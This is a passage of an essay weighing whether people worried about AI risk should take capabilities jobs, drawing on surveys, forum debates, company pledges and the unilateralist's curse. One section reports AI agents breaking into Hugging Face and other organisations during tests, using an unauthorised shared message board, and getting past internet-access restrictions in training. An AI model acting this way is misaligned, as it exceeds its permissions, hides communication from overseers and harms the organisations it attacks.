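Experts disagreed about this trade well before Carlsmith made it. Before GPT-4's release, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Its *Anonymous advice* collects the views of 11 of them. Three opposed such jobs, three largely favoured them, and five gave mixed advice. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew had a range of views, so the even split doesn't show how common each view was.

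One supporter argued that a single researcher hardly speeds up AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the field by 1/6,000. The supporter thought the same person could do much more good by becoming prominent and influencing what other researchers consider acceptable. This comparison assumes an average newcomer for the harm but an exceptional one for the benefit. An opponent in the same survey argued that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large share of progress. The people most likely to have influence may therefore also be the ones who accelerate AI most.

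Another supporter described employees as part of the "conscience" of an organisation. In this supporter's view, they should spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well and the rest questioning what the company is doing, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. A more sceptical respondent would recommend taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job were very senior. The respondent also warned that new employees may gradually come to think AI risk is exaggerated without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them before they joined.

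Only one respondent tried to say how much influence is enough. This person thought the main thing people could change was whether the first two to five companies with transformative AI would trust each other enough to agree on rules. On this view, an employee could justify working on capabilities by honestly making one major company 1% less likely to expect betrayal by another. A change of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. An employee whose idea could bring AGI forward by six months should probably keep it secret. These thresholds make the claim clearer, but nobody can measure a 1% change in one company's trust of another, so employees would have to judge their own success.

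An opponent gave an example in which influence can't replace research time before AGI. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one, and humanity has only five years between building AGI and catastrophe. Researchers can do half of the work in those five years, so they need ten years before AGI to do the other half. If AGI arrives in eight years, a careful company can avert the catastrophe only by extending the five years after it, for example by persuading everyone to stop.

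Ngo once took a more favourable view of the trade. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about four years ago, a critic of capabilities work attributed to him the view that one extra safety researcher was worth enabling five capabilities researchers. The labour formula from earlier shows why that could look reasonable. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, with an exponent of 0.3 for both fields. Five more capabilities researchers speed up their field by 0.15%, which adds about 13 hours' worth of progress a year. One more safety researcher speeds up safety research by 0.3%, which adds about 26 hours' worth. Under these assumptions, the break-even point is ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, because the capabilities field is ten times as large.

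The calculation leaves out any money or competitors that the five attract. It also assumes that safety researchers do nothing to advance capabilities, and Ngo later changed his mind about this. When asked about the debate in 2026, he wrote that the critic had been "significantly closer to the correct position" than he was, and that both of them should have questioned the distinction between safety and capabilities research.

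### Whether employees should speak against the race

Safety-minded employees can help by warning the world only if they are free to speak. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) demanded that people inside AI companies who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race say so publicly. They also wanted influential employees to make their companies let colleagues speak without punishment, and to announce it if a company refused. They asked the safety community to praise people who join a company and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join quietly. They argued that silence keeps people from learning how many insiders are worried and gives an excuse to anyone who wants such a job for other reasons.

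A capabilities researcher at Anthropic, replying to *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, agreed with much of it. The researcher called humanity's approach to AI incredibly reckless and was about 70% confident that halting capabilities progress worldwide for a few decades would be an improvement. They saw acceleration as a downside of their job, but thought the job was probably good overall because it gave Anthropic more influence. They would probably quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same way and those companies were not going to press ahead regardless.

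A weak point in the influence argument is that each employee stays because the others are staying, although many of them might prefer that everyone left. They can't find out how many share that preference unless people say so, which Bagiński and Buteau were asking people to do.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind refused to join a public statement supporting a ban. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, and he expected the statement either to go unnoticed or to reduce his influence inside the company. He also doubted that more than 50 of the company's thousands of employees would sign. A critic answered that a dozen respected people in one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The critic had heard from several elected officials who took AI companies' silence as a sign that the danger was not real. Company leaders often say AI is risky, but they rarely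 ask governments to stop everyone, including their own companies.

The two then discussed what a company would let its employees say publicly. The DeepMind researcher guessed that an employee who kept saying on podcasts that the race should stop would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might be fired if they then ignored instructions. He thought this was normal for a large company and worth accepting. The critic thought that alignment researchers who accepted it were misleading the public, because their presence is one of the main excuses for letting the race continue. Conditions vary, however. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic before joining that he could write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He needs approval only for writing about his work there.

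Some insiders have had influence by leaving. In *Debate*, Ben argued for working at capabilities companies and Lawrence argued against it, with sides assigned at random. Ben defended joining in order to rise through the ranks and then resign dramatically if the company did something unusually corrupt. His example was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose resignation from OpenAI was very influential. Lawrence replied that people keep mentioning Kokotajlo because there are so few examples. He estimated that of the thousands of people who had joined a company citing safety, fewer than ten were in any of the situations that Ben thought could justify joining.

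Ben suggested that new employees publish the conditions under which they would quit, and give three trusted outsiders the power to make them resign if a majority of the three vote for it. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that companies would hire those who did. If he is right, few employees can credibly promise to leave once they no longer have influence.

### What changed the companies' behaviour

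Anthropic's early history contains evidence of influence. Some of its public statements suggested that it was reluctant to push the frontier, and some early investors apparently understood this as a commitment. Carlsmith thinks the reluctance was genuine, because Anthropic made sacrifices to act on it. The reluctance most likely came from the founders' concern about safety. But by July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was competing for the lead. Carlsmith says that giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise, but that if Anthropic did make a promise, people should trust its other safety commitments less.

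Anthropic's commitment to pause has a similar history. In 2023 the company promised to pause the training of larger models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In February 2026 Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Safety-minded people at Anthropic plausibly got it to make the promise, but they did not stop it from weakening its commitment under competition. Carlsmith had written three months earlier that voluntary policies like this one become less reliable as the stakes of competition rise.

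The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees and others signed in July 2026, is easier to credit to safety-minded staff. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the signatories wanted the ability to slow AI down later and did not ask for an immediate pause. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. He wanted to use any extra time for independent audits, better control of AI systems and research into how they work. The letter shows that employees can say alarming things in public without leaving. It doesn't disprove the DeepMind researcher's prediction about how few employees would publicly demand a ban, because the signatories asked for less than that.

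That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Investigators later found that the agents had been using a shared message board without permission. Mowshowitz writes that models had access to the board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the attack. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The same month, Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

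Incidents were the main cause of these pauses. Safety staff may have made the pauses longer or stricter, but they had not prevented the incidents. The same is true of a broader pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model gives some support to the case for writing rules in advance. In 2025 the company had promised to halt development of any model that reached a "critical" level of danger until strong safeguards were in place. It invoked that threshold for Astra in August 2026, locked the model down and took extra precautions. OpenAI had used the threshold to turn concern about a dangerous model into a specific restriction, but only briefly. By early September, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* that the company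 had begun releasing it.

Outside pressure was also increasing. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a motor race under a caution flag, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their old promises to pause and threatening action in the Senate. Outsiders can still use companies' promises in this way after the companies weaken them.

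Geoffrey Irving, who had once supported scaling at OpenAI, concluded that because of the danger, no one at a frontier company could rationally do capabilities research any longer. He rejected the idea that each company must continue because its rivals will, arguing that if one person or company stops, others find it easier to stop too. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. Irving's argument conflicts with Carlsmith's view that some competitors would charge ahead whatever Anthropic did. Both could be partly right, since a pause at Anthropic might influence OpenAI's employees but not a Chinese company.

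On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Altman quickly agreed. This is a plausible case of influence by someone who had long worried about safety, because a chief executive who calls for restraint on his own company gets attention that outside critics rarely do. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that the two companies' pledges had alerted more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the dangers of AI. But Amodei made his call two months after the Hugging Face attack, and after his employees had signed their letter, so it can't be credited to his position alone.

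### Anthropic's delay in November

The best evidence for influence came after the summer's emergencies. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay was at least six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety before training, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

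This is the kind of action Carlsmith hoped a careful company would take. The summer's incidents probably still contributed, since they had shown everyone why the old standard was too low. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days earlier. Its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although a favourable broker's report and its addition to a stock index may explain the rise. The delay is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if stopping threatened its survival.

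Others have suggested more self-interested motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) had already suggested in September that Amodei's call might have been a strategic retreat. UA.News cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down helps the companies because each stronger model costs much more than the last. Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people distrust the industry. A company can benefit financially from a delay that also makes AI safer, so its motive matters mainly for predicting what it will do when profit and safety conflict.

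A six-week delay at Anthropic slows frontier AI development by less than six weeks. OpenAI and Google can keep training, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time. If Anthropic's rivals are close enough behind to replace its capabilities work, they will also soon build whatever it postpones.

The company could have a much larger effect by helping to pass a law that binds everyone. Amodei proposed that companies should at first wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. That wait of about 9 to 13 weeks falls within Habryka's range for how much ChatGPT accelerated AI. If Anthropic's support made such a law 10 percentage points more likely, and the law slowed progress by the full waiting period, that support would delay each new generation of models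 by an average of six to nine days. The actual delay would be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

That estimate depends on politicians. Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips for new models, disagreed with them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei within hours by proposing adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, but they did not say what role the government should play or what should happen to companies that broke the limits. Even if the leading companies all wanted to slow down, a private agreement to do so might count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

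## How strong the case for acceleration must be

Estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI range from one to sixteen weeks, and nobody has measured how much safety research gained from it. A researcher considering capabilities work therefore has to decide how strong the case for it must be. Uncertainty alone does not justify a high standard, because if the researcher's estimates are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, it is reasonable to proceed whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, however rough the numbers. A stricter standard needs some reason to think that the estimates are biased in favor of capabilities work.

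### Conjecture's higher bar

Conjecture argued that, for people who think unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad, in the way that stealing is. Most people accept that stealing is sometimes necessary, but they expect a very good argument for it. Conjecture therefore held that a convincing case for acceleration is not enough and that "the case should be overwhelming."

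The case for acceleration must be strong for two reasons. First, investors, journals and the public reward people who make AI more capable, so those people will look hard for arguments in favour of building it, and will find them sooner than anyone finds the arguments against. Second, any one group can advance capabilities without the agreement of the others.

The DeepMind alignment researcher who had criticised Conjecture's graph also disputed the company's claim about incentives. Commenting on its post, he said he could think of very little writing that tried to persuade safety researchers to advance capabilities: a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by somebody else. He thought much more effort had gone into arguing for caution. He predicted that many alignment researchers are influenced less by money and prestige than by social pressure from other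 safety-minded people, discomfort about contributing to a catastrophe, and a preference for philosophical puzzles over engineering. A commenter who had joined OpenAI disagreed, and reported having been drawn to easier funding and having strongly wanted to believe that the danger was small.

Both may have described their own surroundings accurately. An academic whose friends all work on safety may lose standing by doing capabilities research, while a company founder may become rich from it. The founder should therefore need a stronger case for acceleration than the academic does.

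### The unilateralist's curse

The danger of leaving each group to decide alone has a mathematical form, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, set out. Suppose *N* groups could each take a step that would do more harm than good. Each group wants what is best for everyone and judges the step independently, with probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it is good. The step happens if even one group makes this mistake:

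*P = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

With ten groups and a 10% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one goes ahead, *P*, is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. This is true even if no group is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Incentives make the problem worse. If they raise each group's chance of error to 20%, *P* rises to 89%.

The groups can reduce this risk by requiring stronger arguments before they act. To bring the combined risk back down from 65% to 10%, each of the ten has to reduce its own chance of error to about 1%. If their errors follow a normal distribution, each should act only when the step looks better than neutral by about one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that when the groups do not know in advance whether the step is good or bad, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two groups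 and 1 for four. This supports requiring a stronger case than usual, but not necessarily an overwhelming one. How much better than neutral the step must look depends on the size of the typical error, which is large when estimates of the same effect differ sixteenfold.

The paper gives a historical example that resembles the argument over AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction. He correctly assumed that other scientists were close to the same discovery, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

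Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, or ask how good the step would look if everyone else had judged it harmful. They can also defer to a vote, or to their best guess at its result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February could agree on safety rules.

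Deciding who should vote is hard. The only reason some people can't take a step is that they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. A vote among the leading AI companies would exclude everyone who avoided capabilities work because of the danger, so it would favour building.

### Where the model fits

The model fits decisions that one group can make for everybody, such as publishing a powerful method or showing investors that a new kind of AI product will sell. It does not fit an engineer's decision to join a company of thousands, because that engineer adds a little to work already under way and does not trigger anything alone.

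The 65% figure also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but safety-minded researchers read the same essays and often know one another. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful step would be only 10%, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 65%. The calculation also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. Anthropic's defenders deny this when they say that a careful company at the frontier is better than a careless one. If a developer who doesn't care about safety will soon take the step anyway, restraint by the other groups only delays it.

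Holding back can be a mistake too. When a step is good and any group can take it, one timid group does little harm, since another will probably act. But some good outcomes need everyone to take part, so a single mistaken refusal prevents them. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, citing treaties that every signatory must ratify. A voluntary pause in AI development may work the same way. If a good pause needs five companies to agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 41% of the time. The principle of conformity therefore also counts against a company that keeps racing when the others would stop.

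A common objection is that much human progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also suggest that earlier scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so a push towards acting alone helped them. AI companies already have plenty of people willing to act alone, so the objection has less force here.

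### When small effects add up

Even if one engineer's work triggers nothing on its own, it may still do harm when combined with the work of many others. Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher excused capabilities work because others would soon do it, their small accelerations would quickly add up.

The labour formula from earlier implies that one person in a field of 1,000 equally productive researchers saves the field less than three hours a year, and that a hundred of them save it about eleven days. Because the individual effects add up, being one of many doesn't justify ignoring one's share.

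But benefits add up in much the same way. If each researcher's safety work is worth more than the three hours lost, then a hundred researchers do roughly a hundred times as much good and harm, and the good still outweighs the harm. The argument therefore refutes the claim that one person's effect is too small to matter, but it doesn't settle whether the work is worth doing. The DeepMind researcher similarly pointed out that replaceability can show that capabilities work does little harm, but doesn't give anyone a reason to do it.

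The side effects of ordinary safety research also seem modest in total. Christiano's estimate for the whole group is under 1%, or less than four days a year. A few people who founded companies or scaled up language models had much larger effects. In a later debate, one participant argued that helping to create the AGI companies should count as capabilities work, which would make the safety community responsible for a very significant fraction of the past decade's progress. If so, most of that total came from a few large contributions rather than many negligible ones. A researcher therefore has less reason to worry about making one of many small contributions than about having the rare idea that changes what the whole industry does.

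### Taking part in a harm that would happen anyway

Some people would refuse to help build dangerous AI even if their refusal changed nothing. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, linked this attitude to the medical rule "first, do no harm". He added, without taking a side, that someone can look hypocritical if they build AGI on weekdays and campaign against it at weekends. Christiano, discussing the side effects of safety research, thought people were applying a moral rule where most of the good arguments for such rules do not hold, and he wanted them to compare quantities instead.

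Carlsmith, whose reasons for joining Anthropic had more to do with influence, treats the ethics as a separate question, since a person may do good on balance inside a harmful institution and still be doing something impermissible. He does not try to settle when this is so, and relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are right to be there. He is honest about this, but the intuition is weak evidence because it concerns his friends' conduct, and especially because he was about to join them.

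He also considers decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Under some theories, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. This undermines the excuse that others will do it anyway, because some of them may be using the same excuse. On this view, AI developers are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by racing but all would do better if they all stopped. Each developer should then stop, because that is what it wants every developer to do.

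Carlsmith replies that some developers say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't depend on the same reasoning, so Anthropic cannot treat its own decision as a decision for them too. Stopping might therefore not end the race, but it could still achieve more than one company can alone, because other developers may reason as Anthropic does. If five of ten equal developers reason alike and the other five will go ahead regardless, each of the first five should consider what would happen if half the industry stopped. That could slow AI considerably. The same comparison is right for groups of alignment researchers who each expect another such group to build the product.

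Carlsmith warns against using the claim that others will build the technology anyway as an excuse when one mainly wants to be involved.

### When caution stops useful work

A high bar for capabilities work can also discourage safety work. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that this has already happened, and that people avoid whole research topics, decline to publish alignment results and stay out of businesses that merely use AI. It predicts that if everyone who worries about AI leaves the field, the remaining researchers will tell governments there is nothing to worry about. A commenter replied that researchers such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio are credible because they do not work for the leading companies. The answer was that both had first earned their standing by publishing AI research, which the community now discourages.

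The post's writer also thought that fear distorts people's estimates, making them quick to believe that a paper will indirectly bring catastrophe closer but doubtful of equally indirect benefits. Conjecture worried about the opposite bias, and both probably exist. The writer wanted most people to stop thinking about acceleration and ask only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes objected that some projects speed AI up enormously for a tiny gain in safety, and that people who ignore acceleration cannot recognise these projects. The writer was also overconfident in claiming that withdrawal is a bad trade on nearly any view of slowing AI, because the post never estimates how much time withdrawal saves.

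Christiano gave an example of what too much caution could cost. He would prefer a project that produced ten units of safety progress and one unit of capabilities progress to a project that took one unit of safety and none of capabilities. If each unit of capabilities progress cancels *X* units of safety progress, the first project is better when

*10 − X > 1, so X < 9*

He was answering a commenter who accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what matters, but thought that uncertainty, competition and wishful thinking make it a poor guide to decisions. The commenter wanted researchers simply to aim for as little capabilities progress as possible. A simple rule like this may work better than a calculation that people are tempted to skew, but it works worst for projects with large safety benefits and small side effects, which many researchers hope to find.

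Byrnes preferred to judge each case separately and to keep checking. For example, someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should later ask what they are actually working on, whether they have argued for what they intended to, and whether their colleagues have changed their views in ways they would once have rejected. Another commenter thought that people early in their careers should worry less about side effects, since the worry might stop them from acting, but should become more careful as they advance.

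### Doing the work without publishing it

Researchers can sometimes avoid the choice by continuing their work but keeping the results private. Byrnes, who expects someone else to eventually publish any idea essential to AGI, often does this. He publishes other ideas when the benefits seem larger, but says these decisions are stressful and that he will never know whether they were right.

Keeping an idea secret makes sense when it would help developers a lot and other safety researchers very little. Secrecy avoids the unilateralist's curse only if everyone with the idea keeps quiet, because one publication reveals it to all. If ten groups have the same idea, one group's silence may delay publication very little. Secrecy is also less useful inside a frontier company, which can use an employee's method without publishing it.

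Keeping safety research private harms other safety researchers. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. According to an insider quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, MIRI feared that even talking to other alignment researchers would spread useful ways of thinking to OpenAI. The insider later concluded that MIRI had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

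A rough calculation from another LessWrong discussion suggests that general secrecy would slow safety research much more than capabilities research. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by ten to one, and that not publishing would halve the rate of safety progress. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, they would speed it up by less than 10%. The calculation does not apply to the occasional idea that is far more useful to developers than an average researcher's work, so it supports publishing by default and withholding the exceptions. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis similarly advise people who study the inner workings of models to prefer topics with few uses in capabilities, and to share riskier results only with selected people.

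### Shares in AI companies

The people who judge these cases may have money at stake. AI companies pay many employees partly in *equity* (shares or rights to shares). An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $400,000 if a decision to halt training cut the share price by a fifth. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a reader asked why someone who might have to judge whether Claude was safe would accept such a stake.

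Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Equity could bias an employee's judgement, and could also make an honest employee want something different from what is best for the world. He still planned to accept equity for the time being, and said he would reconsider as he learned more about his role. He wanted money to donate, but also to support his family and have more freedom.

An Anthropic employee who already held equity said it hardly affected their decisions. They could not remember ever thinking about its value when they argued inside the company for something commercially costly. They had made a binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They thought their friends, their secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing what was going on biased them much more. Someone replied that people often fail to notice what influences them.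 Another participant accepted that colleagues' beliefs might distort judgement more than shares do, but concluded that employees should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist their colleagues' influence.

Pledging shares to charity removes most of the personal gain but not all of the conflict of interest. The employee reported that Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. A person who plans to fund AI safety this way still has a strong reason to want the share price to rise, and may trust that reason more readily because it is unselfish.

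Equity can occasionally help an employee get a hearing. One commenter noted that colleagues may take a call for caution more seriously from someone who would lose money along with them. Outsiders are less likely to be persuaded, since many already believe that companies advertise the danger of AI to make their products look powerful. Companies could pay safety staff the same total amount in cash, which would remove their financial stake without making the jobs less attractive. Carlsmith raised this option but was unsure which policy would be best overall. Employees paid in cash would still want to keep a good salary, and colleagues who believe in the company would still influence them.

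### A proposal to study the question

*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal written while researchers were debating the release of GPT-2, suggested investigating these questions systematically. It described some consensus that safety researchers need not worry much about advancing capabilities, because somebody else would probably do the same work within six months. The researcher who wrote it mostly agreed, having passed up several ambitious capabilities projects and then seen other people do them soon afterwards. But nobody seemed to have examined the belief thoroughly, and safety researchers had an obvious motive for holding it, since it let them continue their work.

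Under the proposal, one to four people would spend up to two years on the question if early work looked promising. They would write practical guidelines on when and how much a researcher should worry about advancing capabilities, and whether to drop a project or only change how they publish it.

Parts of this work now exist. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave researchers a way to report how a method affects safety and capabilities. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* considers the problem for a single field, and agrees with critics that understanding models better can also help developers improve them. Cunningham and colleagues have modelled how heavily research depends on people and on computing. Nobody appears to have combined such work into the proposed general guidelines.

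The most useful missing number is probably the replacement delay, which researchers could measure fairly easily. Safety researchers who decide against a capabilities project could deposit a dated description with a trusted third party, who would record when somebody else published the same idea. A few hundred entries would show whether a six-month delay is typical. They would also include ideas that nobody else ever published, which researchers relying on memory are likely to miss.
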